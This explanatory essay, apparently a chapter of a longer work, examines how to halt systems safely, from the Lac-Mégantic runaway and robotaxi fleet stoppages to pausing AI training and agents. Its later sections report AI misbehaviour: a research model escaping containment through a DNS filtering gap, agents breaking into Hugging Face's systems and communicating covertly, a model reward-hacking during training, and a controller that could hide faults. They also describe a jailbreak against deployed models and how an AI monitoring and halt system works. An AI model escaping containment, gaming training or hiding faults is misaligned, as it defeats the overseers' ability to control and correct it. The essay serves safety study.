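The train started to move at 12:58 a.m., just under an hour after the shutdown. It reached 65 miles an hour and derailed in the centre of Lac-Mégantic at about 1:15. About six million litres of oil escaped and burned, and 47 people died. The locomotives separated from the cars and stopped on an uphill stretch of track beyond the town. About ninety minutes later, some of them rolled back towards the town because their brakes had cooled and loosened and nobody had yet secured them.

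The train had several protections that could have dealt with a stopped locomotive, but none of them worked that night. The automatic brakes respond when pressure in the brake pipe drops by about three pounds per square inch a minute, so that ordinary fluctuations don't set them off. That night the pressure was dropping by only about one pound per square inch a minute. A safety device in the cab usually applies the brakes when someone cuts the power, but a previous owner had wired this one straight to the battery. Investigators found the same fault in five of the eight locomotives they tested. Two of the train's other locomotives could restart themselves when air pressure fell, but the engineer had shut them down by hand, which prevented this.

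People could also have intervened. The track foreman the railway sent to meet the firefighters had no experience operating locomotives. The traffic controller at Farnham knew that no locomotive was running, but assumed that the engineer had set enough hand brakes, as the rules required. Calling an engineer back to start another locomotive would have delayed the morning departure. The firefighters had to stop the engine because its oil was feeding the fire, but someone then needed to secure the train, for example by starting another locomotive or setting more hand brakes.

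Setting more hand brakes would not have taken long. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada calculated that the train needed 15 to 20, given how the engineer had stopped it. In a trial with a similar train, shutting down four locomotives and setting 18 hand brakes took eight minutes longer than shutting them down and setting seven. The company's chart gave a minimum of nine for a train of this length, which would also have been too few. The rules required a test with the air brakes off because the minimum might not be enough.

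The weakness had probably gone unnoticed because crews at Nantes always left a locomotive running. Its compressor kept the air brakes on, and these could hold a train whatever the state of its hand brakes. Since the trains stayed in place each night, the crews seemed to be securing them properly. An AI controller can hide weaknesses in the same way, for example by adjusting a pump to compensate for a valve that has begun to stick, so that nobody notices the fault.

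### The rules on securing trains

Less than three weeks after the accident, the Canadian government ordered railways not to leave locomotives unattended on a main track while coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods. It also required at least two crew members on such trains. A new version of Rule 112, which covers parked trains, then required the employee who secures a train to confirm with a colleague how it is secured.

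The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB Recommendation R14-04*, which tracks the response to one of the board's proposals, describes a stricter rule for securing parked trains that took effect in October 2015. The rule includes a chart of how many hand brakes a train needs for its weight and the slope. A train of 10,000 to 14,000 tons on a 1 per cent grade needs 26 hand brakes, plus those on its leading locomotives. The Lac-Mégantic train weighed about 10,300 tons and stood on a grade of 0.92 per cent. On main track, crews must also use another physical safeguard, such as a derail, which tips a runaway train off the rails before it can gather speed.

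The board still rated the government's response only "Satisfactory in Part" in March 2026. One objection was that the additional safeguard can be the air brakes, which leak at an unpredictable rate. The board also noted that runaways had risen from 30 in 2014 to 42 in 2015. The government replied that the count included small movements in rail yards and cars that a derail had stopped. The stricter rule was in force for only the last eleven weeks of 2015, so that year's total is weak evidence of whether the rule worked.

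An American proposal addressed what went wrong at Nantes more directly. In April 2014 the Federal Railroad Administration announced plans to require railways to have procedures for checking that a train is still secure after emergency responders have dealt with it. Firefighters can't be expected to know how a train's brakes work, so someone who does has to inspect the train after they shut down anything on it.

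### Passive cooling and its limits

A nuclear engineer could fairly object that old or flawed designs caused these accidents. No Western regulator would have licensed Chernobyl's control rods, newer plants don't depend on diesel generators in a basement, and the railway had repaired its locomotive's engine with a material that was too weak. The best way to remove decay heat is passive cooling, which relies on gravity, evaporation and the natural rise of warm fluids instead of pumps.

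The Westinghouse AP1000, which entered service in China in 2018, can cool its core for 72 hours without pumps, outside or diesel power, or an operator. If the plant loses power, valves open and water circulates by natural convection between the core and a large pool inside the steel containment vessel. The pool eventually boils, and its steam condenses on the inside of the vessel and runs back down. Water from a tank on the roof flows over the outside of the vessel and evaporates, and a natural draught of air carries the heat away.

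Passive cooling leaves the reactor in a safe state in the strict sense, because the designers state how long that state lasts. The water tank has to be very large, since a 3,000-megawatt core could boil away about 1,600 tonnes of water in three days. The core is still producing about 10 megawatts at the end of that time, so people have to arrange more water before then. The hazard remains, but operators have three days to prepare for it, whereas those at Fukushima had less than an hour before the tsunami arrived.

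Passive cooling can also fail if a valve is in the wrong position, as Fukushima showed. Unit 1 had a passive isolation condenser, in which steam from the reactor passed through a tank of cool water, condensed and flowed back by gravity. Its valves were designed to close if a pipe broke, to keep radioactive steam from escaping, and the control circuit responded to a loss of its own power as it would to a break. Shortly before the tsunami, operators had closed a valve by hand because the condenser was cooling the reactor faster than their procedures allowed. When the flood cut the power, the circuit signalled the valves to close, and for hours managers wrongly believed that the condenser was working. The design was fail-safe against a leak but made overheating more likely. In the AP1000, by contrast, the valves that start the emergency cooling open when they lose power.

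Trains have had a passive safe state for much longer. The Canadian government notes that enough hand brakes will hold a train almost indefinitely in any weather. The train at Nantes had a hand brake on every car, and tightening about a dozen more of them would have prevented the accident without a newer design.

The hand-brake test in the rules is also a good model for finding out what hazards a running system is preventing. The engineer has to release all the air brakes while still on board, check whether the train stays put, and reapply them if it moves. Operators could test an AI controller similarly by suspending its control for a while, with staff ready to restore it. Such a trial has to be safe in itself, which at Chernobyl it would not have been. It also has to remove the support itself, not just switch off its source. If the engineer had shut down the last locomotive and watched the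 train for ten minutes, he would have seen nothing wrong, because the pressure in its brakes did not begin to fall until fifteen minutes after the engine stopped.

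## Stopping vehicles: robotaxis, trains and aircraft

A stopped car is much easier to hold in place than the oil train at Lac-Mégantic. Most of the remaining danger comes from where the car has stopped, because another driver may hit it or it may block an ambulance. Robotaxis, which are taxis that AI drives with nobody at the wheel, have to find a stopping place themselves, so their designers have had to define a proper stop.

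### The minimal risk condition

Designers call the result of a proper stop a "minimal risk condition". SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard for levels of driving automation, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the automation fails, but at level 4, which covers driverless taxis, the car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

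The standard allows three kinds of stop, and the choice depends on the fault, the design and the road. Each has a different balance between the risk of carrying it out and the hazard that remains once the vehicle has stopped.

| Choice | Danger on the way | Danger once stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the current lane | Brief, though a following driver may not brake in time | Traffic may hit the car, and the car blocks the lane |
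| Pull over out of traffic | The car must change lanes, perhaps with damaged sensors | Low on a wide shoulder |
| Drive on to a depot | The fault may get worse during the drive | Lowest |

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that "minimal" risk need not be the lowest available and that the standard excludes safety from its scope. The definition also considers only one hazard, a crash, and does not specify how long the condition must last. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) identifies the underlying assumption that a car is less likely to have an accident if it moves less.

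The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has a different objection. If the condition is whatever a car can manage with its current faults, then any car that stops has achieved it, and level 4 is no different from level 3. In a 2022 post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith separates this "attainable" condition from the "expected" one, which is what a working driving system could achieve with that vehicle on that road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both conditions may be a stop in the lane. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car may have to stop in the lane, but a working system would have reached the shoulder, so Smith counts the stop as a failure. At a minimum, the expected condition would require the car to leave active lanes unless the vehicle or its surroundings prevent it.

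The right choice also depends on the type of road. *Automated vehicles* (2026) notes that stopping in a motorway lane is usually not considered safe, so there is strong reason to get the car moving again or on to the shoulder. On slower roads, staying put is less dangerous, and a remote operator may reasonably leave the car where it is even if it could drive, because restarting carries its own risk.

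### The Cruise accident: moving to a better place

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, seriously injured a woman in San Francisco by moving off too soon. A human driver in a Nissan had hit her as she crossed against the signal, throwing her in front of the robotaxi, and then fled. Cruise (2024) released a law firm's investigation and a technical analysis by the engineering consultants Exponent. The following account draws on Koopman's combined timeline from the two reports.

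| Seconds after the robotaxi hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car was travelling at 18.6 mph and had just begun to brake |
| 0.23 | A front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | The car stopped |
| 1.83 | The car began to pull over, with her underneath |
| 3.8 | A wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car |
| 5.8 | The software detected a mismatch between the wheels and began to stop the car |
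| 8.8 | The car came to rest, about 20 feet further on |

The software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, for which it was programmed to stop in the outermost lane. A correct classification would have led to an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected that position and drove on. Exponent names the wrong classification as the root cause and the map error as a contributing factor.

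One of the car's cameras showed the woman's lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them. The car stopped dragging her only because her body had made one rear wheel turn differently from the others, which the software treats as a fault in the car. Otherwise, according to Koopman, the dragging might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Pulling over is a sensible response to a glancing collision with another car, and it would even have met Smith's minimum standard. A person under the car is surely a circumstance that prevents a move, but that exception only helps if the software detects the person. Koopman therefore recommends that after any detected collision the car wait briefly for remote staff, and not move until the position of everyone nearby is clear. The Cruise car waited a twentieth of a second before pulling over. Cruise's remote staff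 connected within five seconds, and one of them reported seeing the woman on the bonnet and hearing the bumps.

Waiting carries a risk that depends on the road. Suppose that a car standing in a city lane has a 1 in 5,000 chance each minute of being hit and causing a serious injury. A two-minute wait then adds a risk of 1 in 2,500. If moving off would injure a trapped person about as seriously, waiting is better whenever the chance that somebody is trapped exceeds 1 in 2,500, and it surely does when a car has just hit something it cannot identify. On a motorway, standing still might be a hundred times more dangerous. The same wait would then carry a 4 per cent risk, and pulling over could well be safer. These figures are invented, but a single rule for all roads would probably be a mistake.

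Koopman suggests that public anger at robotaxis blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that moved so quickly. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), a shorter paper, adds that Cruise could have kept a safety driver in the car while the technology was still developing.

The car's final position met the standard's description of a stable, stopped condition, although one of its wheels was on the woman's leg. By then, moving it again without help could have injured her further. Emergency crews arrived about eight minutes after the impact and asked Cruise to keep the car still while they freed her.

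Cruise kept the rest of its fleet running. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November.

### The San Francisco blackout: a fleet waiting for answers

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, did make its cars wait for a person's approval in some situations. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it also requests confirmation from remote staff that it can go, and it stays where it is until they reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks early on, out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

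For the first few hours they worked again. At about 5 p.m. the requests began arriving faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m., told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. This halted the service but left the driving software running, so most of the cars could still move themselves. Waymo had already been recalling some cars since about 3 p.m. because its own facilities, including depots, had lost power.

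Waymo (2026) reports in a filing to the state's utilities commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the state's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. That figure counts stops, an average of nearly two per car, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both reported it as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Over 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that emergency workers moved two more, but the city has records of at least four incidents in which city workers moved cars.

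The total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the confirmation checks. It also doesn't show how long the longest stops lasted, which matters more to an ambulance crew. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

The city's own records are incomplete, because its staff were busy with the emergency. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate reports involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Among the effects on emergency services and transit were the following:

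- A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.
- Firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a Waymo to make room for other crews.
- Another Waymo blocked a fire engine on its way to a second fire. A dispatcher who rang for help was still on hold 21 minutes after the city had first told robotaxi companies to avoid the area.
- Stopped Waymos blocked public transit vehicles in seven reported incidents, one of them for 41 minutes.

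Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's emergency hotline, one of which lasted 53 minutes, on a day when 911 calls were already about 40 per cent above average. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Suspending a service doesn't clear the road, so an official who ordered such a halt would have to expect the disruption to continue for some hours.

### Why one car's safe stop can be a fleet's hazard

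The cars ran into trouble because they all needed help for the same reason at the same time. In March 2026, Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles, according to KQED. Suppose that all 70 are on duty, that each request takes a minute, and that each car normally makes one request an hour. The staff then receive 50 requests a minute and can answer 70, so they can keep up as long as the cars' problems are unrelated. If a blackout makes 800 of the cars ask every ten minutes instead, requests rise to about 117 a minute, and the queue at first grows by about 47 cars every minute.

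The harm also grows faster than the number of stopped cars, so a stop that is reasonably safe for one car can be a serious hazard when a whole fleet makes it. An ambulance driver can usually go around one blocked junction. Suppose there are two separate routes to a hospital, each with ten junctions, and stopped cars block one junction in 200 at random. Each route then has about a 5 per cent chance of being blocked, and both are blocked on only about one trip in 420. If the cars block one junction in ten, each route has a 65 per cent chance of being blocked, and both are blocked on 42 per cent of trips. With twenty times as many blocked junctions, the ambulance is nearly 180 times as likely to have no clear route.

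In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith observed that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the company's system handles each car separately. Smith also thinks that a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

Cruise's car moved after a collision before anyone could check on it, while Waymo's cars waited too long at dark traffic signals for a remote check. The two lessons are compatible because the situations call for different rules. Collisions are rare and mostly unrelated, so a small remote staff can review each one before the car moves. But hundreds of traffic signals can go dark at once, so cars need a rule they can follow without an answer, such as leaving the junction and parking nearby if nobody replies within a minute.

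Waymo's changes go partly in this direction. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more information so they request confirmation less often. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals also triggers an alert so that staff can act sooner. Waymo has given its hotline staff more training and introduced a way to rank urgent problems. But at a hearing in March, its representatives would not commit to linking the city's "avoid the area" messages directly to the cars' software, or say how many extra staff it had hired. The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet and to have companies test them in joint exercises. A 2024 state law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds.

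### Other fleet stoppages in 2026

Gioino (2026) reported that on 31 March 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service froze at the same time in Wuhan, in central China, some of them on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the police suspected a system failure and that nobody was hurt. But Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of other vehicles running into some of the stopped cars. The doors could be opened, according to a Reuters story on GDN Online, but some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic.

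Most of Waymo's cars in the blackout could drive away once they had an answer or the road cleared. The frozen cars in Wuhan needed another way off the road. SAE's standard gives examples of what a designer can provide, including a backup power source and a second computer that takes over when the first fails. Such equipment helps only if it doesn't share the fault, and a second copy of the same faulty software might freeze too. After the Wuhan outage, China suspended new licences for level 4 vehicles and told local governments to tighten safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The suspension also stopped companies from expanding their fleets, a cautious measure that didn't leave any more cars stopped in the road.

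Waiting in traffic can also turn a temporary stop into a lasting one. On 4 July, Waymo cars idling in San Francisco's holiday gridlock ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). A stationary robotaxi still uses electricity for its computers and sensors, so it can move itself to a better place only while the charge lasts. In November a storm flooded streets in the same city, and several Waymo cars got stuck and caused traffic jams. Waymo again paused the service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Better handling of dark signals would not have prevented either stoppage.

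### Trains: carry on to the platform

In all these cases, where the vehicles stopped mattered as much as whether they stopped. Railways have long had to plan for this, because a train that halts between stations blocks the trains behind it and leaves its passengers far from help. Perez uses the term "networked stop" for stops on railways.

On many trains, a passenger who pulls the alarm between stations alerts the driver but doesn't stop the train immediately. The driver can continue to the next platform, where passengers can step out onto firm ground and ambulance crews can reach the carriages. If the train stopped in a tunnel because of smoke, passengers might have to walk out beside electrified rails, so staying on board for two more minutes is usually less risky. A driver whose train is losing power has to reconsider, because the train may not reach the platform.

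The safety of a stop also depends on passengers believing that somebody has responded. On 25 August 2013, passengers on a London Underground train noticed smoke and a smell of burning as it was leaving Holland Park station. One of them pulled an alarm, and the train stopped with part of it still beside the platform. For about four minutes the doors stayed shut, and passengers heard little or nothing from the driver and saw no staff outside. Thirteen people, including children, climbed over the barriers between the carriages to reach the platform. The silence had led them to take a new risk, because the train could have killed them if it had moved while they were climbing.

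A robotaxi has no driver to make an announcement. Waymo tells riders to stay seated with their belts on if a car cannot proceed, though they may leave if they choose, and its support staff contact them when the software detects an interrupted trip. That should work for a single car, but if a hundred cars stop at the same time, the staff have to contact the riders in all of them. It would help if each car could play a recorded message telling riders what had happened and whether it was safe to get out.

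### Aircraft: finish the flight and do not take off again

An airliner cannot stop in the air, so any order to halt a fleet has to allow for the aircraft already flying. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to faulty sensor readings. On 13 March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the type. Its order let aircraft in the air complete their flights but barred them from taking off again.

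Letting the flights finish left passengers on a suspect aircraft for some hours, but the alternatives were poor. Both earlier flights had crashed within about 15 minutes of take-off, so aircraft already cruising were past the stage at which the fault had proved fatal. Sending every crew to the nearest runway would have meant unplanned landings, some at unfamiliar airports, and would have shortened the time in the air only modestly. If the fault had been a crack that grew with every minute of flight, landing at the nearest suitable runway would have been the better choice.

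The agency lifted the grounding order in November 2020, after Boeing had redesigned the software. The agency also required changes to the aircraft and new pilot training before airlines could fly passengers in them again.

An order to halt a robotaxi fleet could take much the same form. The cars would accept no new trips, and each would either finish its current trip or park at the first suitable place out of traffic, depending on how soon the fault is likely to cause harm. Somebody would have to find those places beforehand. If the 829 Waymos in the blackout area all parked at once, they would need about five kilometres of free kerb, at six metres a car.

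## Halting AI services and software agents in mid-task

Halting software is often much easier than halting a robotaxi fleet, because stopped cars still take up road and the company has to find somewhere to put them. Halting a training run mostly delays the company's own work. But withdrawing a public service leaves customers without it, and halting an AI agent in the middle of a task can leave other people's records half changed.

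### What a training run loses when it stops

Training a large model means adjusting its weights in many small steps, often for weeks. Some of the thousands of chips involved will fail in that time, so the training program regularly saves a checkpoint. The checkpoint holds the weights, the settings that determine the next adjustment, and the place reached in the training data. After a stop, the program resumes from the latest checkpoint and loses only the work done since it was saved.

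In 1974 the computer scientist John Young published a rule of thumb for how often to save:

*interval between checkpoints* = √(2 × *time to save* × *average time between failures*)

If saving takes one minute and something fails every four hours, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 240), or about 22 minutes. A halt without warning then loses 11 minutes of work on average. On 10,000 chips at $3 an hour each, that is about $5,500. With a minute's notice, the program can save first and lose almost nothing. Leaving the chips idle afterwards costs $720,000 a day, though the company can use them for other jobs.

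Stopping a training run does little damage, and outside users rarely depend on a model that is still in training. A training run therefore comes close to the off-switch game's assumption that being off is worth zero.

A checkpoint also preserves any fault the model had when the program saved it. According to Perez, Anthropic rolled back the training of its Mythos Preview model in February 2026 after finding that the model had learned to score well without doing the intended task. This meant returning the model to an earlier state and losing what it had learned since.

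Loading a checkpoint does not undo changes a model has made outside the training system. Companies now train models to act as agents by having them run code and use tools. If a model posts a file on the internet during training, loading an earlier checkpoint does not remove the file.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September 2026, a research model at OpenAI got out of an environment that was supposed to be offline. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot about a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have followed but did not, and the run continued for another two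 and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and running them with tools. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. The public learned of it on 25 September. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and expected to need to pause again as AI developed.

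The pause applied to research, so customers could keep using models that OpenAI had already released. The company had halted some research earlier in the summer, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the security work that followed. A pause in evaluation also delays the tests that would show whether a model is safe, which may be why the company moved safety and alignment work into its new, more secure environments first.

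In these cases, restarting a model is riskier than stopping it, because the danger can return. After the Hugging Face incident, staff checked research jobs one by one before letting them resume, and the largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold in mid-August. In September, OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that had escaped and planned a new run with changes to its alignment training. Frontier training as a whole resumed without live internet access, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) also reports.

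OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. This is reasonable for a training run because the model can stay off while staff write the documents, whereas a water company could not leave its pumps off for that long.

### Stopping a research job within 35 seconds

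OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps. A monitoring model checks the research model's reasoning and actions and, depending on the risk, either raises an alert or pauses the job directly. To stop a job, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests output, the software that runs the research model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses. The delay arises because that software keeps a temporary copy of recent permissions, which can be out of date.

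An agent that takes one action every five seconds can take seven more in 35 seconds, but it could take 1,800 in the two and a half hours that the September run continued. The 35 seconds begin only when a person or the monitoring system decides to stop the job. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of monitoring detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that the alert was false, and were expected to pause the activity if they could not. Pausing when in doubt is sensible here because a needless pause does so little harm.

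Control Room is fail-safe, like a spring-loaded fuel valve. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the jobs it covers get no output from their models until it works again. One fault could therefore halt all of OpenAI's frontier research at once, which would be expensive but not dangerous. If a service that set pump speeds for a hundred chemical plants used the same arrangement, one fault could leave all of them without a controller. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI handles its public services separately and has other procedures for taking their models offline.

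The system also works by refusing requests for model output. If a model has already started a program that copies files, the program may be able to finish without further output, so someone may have to stop it separately.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw two models that people were already using. It had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with automatic filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

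On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The government's reason was that someone had demonstrated a way round the safeguards. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Axios reported in a headline the next day that the deadline was 90 minutes.

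The halt cut off more users than the order required. If Anthropic had been able to separate users by nationality, American customers would have kept the service. A company can't build that kind of control in 90 minutes, so it needs to decide beforehand which groups of users it might have to cut off separately.

The government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 by 26 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated method. Restarting the old version without this filter would have brought back the weakness.

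The harm from such a withdrawal depends less on the number of users than on what they have built around the model. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so few businesses can have relied on it for anything important. The order did not cover Anthropic's older models, so a customer who had switched to Fable 5 on 10 June could probably switch back. The Mythos 5 group had more at stake, since a security team that loses its best tool for finding software flaws may leave some flaws open to attackers for longer. The same order after a year of use would disrupt both groups much more.

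Outsiders cannot easily judge whether this halt was worthwhile, because the government disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic argued that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. If Anthropic was right, withdrawing the models removed little danger. If the method exposed something more serious, going 19 days without a product that had been out for three days was a modest loss.

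OpenAI had an easier choice that month, when the government asked it to delay GPT-5.6, because customers did not yet depend on the model. Governments that want to stop a model therefore have good reason to do so before its release if they can.

*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for a shutdown. At a minimum, each organisation would need to list the tasks that use a particular model and note how long each task could wait and what could replace the model.

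### Why Amazon's cloud took longer to restart than to repair

A service can also stay down after the original problem is gone. On the night of 19 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to much of the internet, had a major outage at its data centres in northern Virginia. The outage was an accident unrelated to halting AI, but the company's published account describes the restart in unusual detail.

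The trouble began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. A timing fault in the software that manages network addresses left the address of a large database service blank, so other programs could not find it. Engineers restored the address at 2:25 a.m., but customers could not reliably start new virtual machines (rented computers) until 1:50 p.m., more than eleven hours later.

The delay began in a program that manages the physical servers. It must keep renewing a "lease" on each server, and it needed the database to do so. Many leases ran out during the outage. Virtual machines already running carried on, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease. When the database came back, the program tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. Each attempt took so long that it expired before it finished and went back into the queue, which AWS calls "congestive collapse".

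A working system can stop making progress when too many requests arrive at once. As a simplified example, suppose a program can renew 100 leases a second, and a request expires after 60 seconds. If 100,000 servers need renewal at the same moment, the first 6,000 succeed. The other 94,000 requests expire and their senders try again, but the expired requests are still in the queue. The program spends the next quarter of an hour processing them, and by then the retries have expired too. If engineers admit only 5,000 requests at a time, each group takes 50 seconds and all 100,000 leases are renewed in under 17 minutes.

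The AWS engineers did something similar. They had no established procedure for this. After trying several other measures, they limited the incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some of the program's machines to clear the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m., but a backlog of network settings then delayed new virtual machines until mid-morning.

Automatic health checks, meant to protect the system, made this worse. They tested new machines whose network settings had not yet arrived, found them faulty and took them out of service, then put them back when a later check succeeded. This removed some working capacity, and at 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic removal. Refineries bypass some of their automatic shutdowns at start-up for much the same reason.

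An AI company that restarts a popular model could face a similar rush, because programs that lost the service may all be retrying. The company can readmit customers in groups, and customers can set their programs to wait for random, increasingly long intervals between attempts. A company that halts its service deliberately can plan this beforehand.

### Six places to halt an agent

An agent running on Fable 5 when Anthropic withdrew the model would have lost access to it between steps, while the program that carried out the agent's actions kept running. Perez lists six places where someone can halt an agent and points out that none of them stops everything.

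Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records from a company's old database to a new one, in batches of 200. For each batch, its program reads the records into memory, deletes them from the old database and writes them to the new one. Somebody halts the agent just after it deletes the 37th batch. The new database then holds 7,200 records and the old one 2,600. The other 200 exist only in the program's memory, and what happens to them depends on where the halt takes place.

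| Place of the halt | Who usually controls it | What can continue | The 200 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions already issued | Saved if the program already has the order to write them; otherwise they wait in memory |
| Access to tools and services | Company using the agent | The program can retry or use another route | Wait in memory if the new database is what it can no longer reach |
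| The program's server | That company or its cloud provider | The model, for other users; a copy of the program started elsewhere | Lost from memory |
| The model's servers | Model provider | The program, and actions it has already begun | Same as for the model's output |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | The program, if it runs on other machines | Same as for the model's output |
| The power supply | Electricity company or data centre | Everything the agent has already changed elsewhere | Lost if the program's server goes off |

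The first three columns follow Perez, and the last applies the list to the example. The halts that look most decisive are the worst for these customers. Turning off the program's server erases their records unless the company has a backup. A power cut can also damage the logs that would show which 200 customers are missing.

In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through a shared store of software components. Perez counts that channel as another place to intervene. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion from its own side without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

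An order to halt also has to come from someone entitled to give it. Perez cites a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Making the agent more willing to obey stop commands would have made this worse. An agent should check who is giving the order, and a stop command should not give it permission to delete anything.

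### Making an interruption harmless

The simplest remedy for the migration is to reorder the steps. The program could copy each batch to the new database, check the copy, and only then delete the originals. A halt at any moment would then leave every customer's record in at least one database. Some records might be in both, which can cause problems such as double billing, but staff can find and remove duplicates much more easily than they can recreate lost records.

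Databases also offer a stronger protection called a transaction, a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all. The program marks the start of the group, makes the changes and then gives a "commit" instruction. If the program stops before the commit, the database uses its log to undo the changes, which is called rollback. For example, if a program moving $100 between two accounts at one bank halts after taking the money from the first account and before adding it to the second, the database puts the $100 back in the first.

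An ordinary transaction covers only one database, and the migration involves two. Engineers can link them with a procedure called two-phase commit. A coordinating program first sends both databases a request to prepare. Each saves the planned changes, locks the records and replies that it is ready, after which it must make the changes if instructed. When both have replied that they are ready, the coordinator sends the instruction to commit.

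The procedure prevents the loss of the 200 records, but it can leave them locked. If somebody halts the coordinator after both databases have promised to commit but before it has told them to do so, neither database can safely decide alone whether to commit. The records then stay locked until the coordinator returns or a person settles the matter. This state is safe against data loss, but the 200 customers may be unable to place an order or change an address, and the harm from the outage grows the longer it lasts.

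Perez notes that many agents already in use lack transactional safeguards and rollback. Some of their tools cannot provide these either, because a web form or an email account has no commit instruction that covers the agent's other steps.

### Emails, payments and other actions with no undo

When a program cannot roll back a step, it can take a compensating action, a new step meant to cancel the effect of the earlier one. The computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem set out this method in 1987 for database tasks too long to run as one transaction. They divided each task into smaller transactions and gave each transaction a compensating action to run if the task had to be abandoned. If a travel agent's program books a flight and a hotel but then finds no car available, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

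Cancelling a flight doesn't fully undo the booking. The airline may charge a fee, and another traveller may have missed the last seat. A refund returns the money from a mistaken payment, but the account may have been overdrawn for three days. If an agent sells $100,000 of shares by mistake and the price rises 3 per cent before anyone buys them back, undoing the sale costs $3,000 plus fees. A sender can correct an email, but the recipient may already have acted on the first message.

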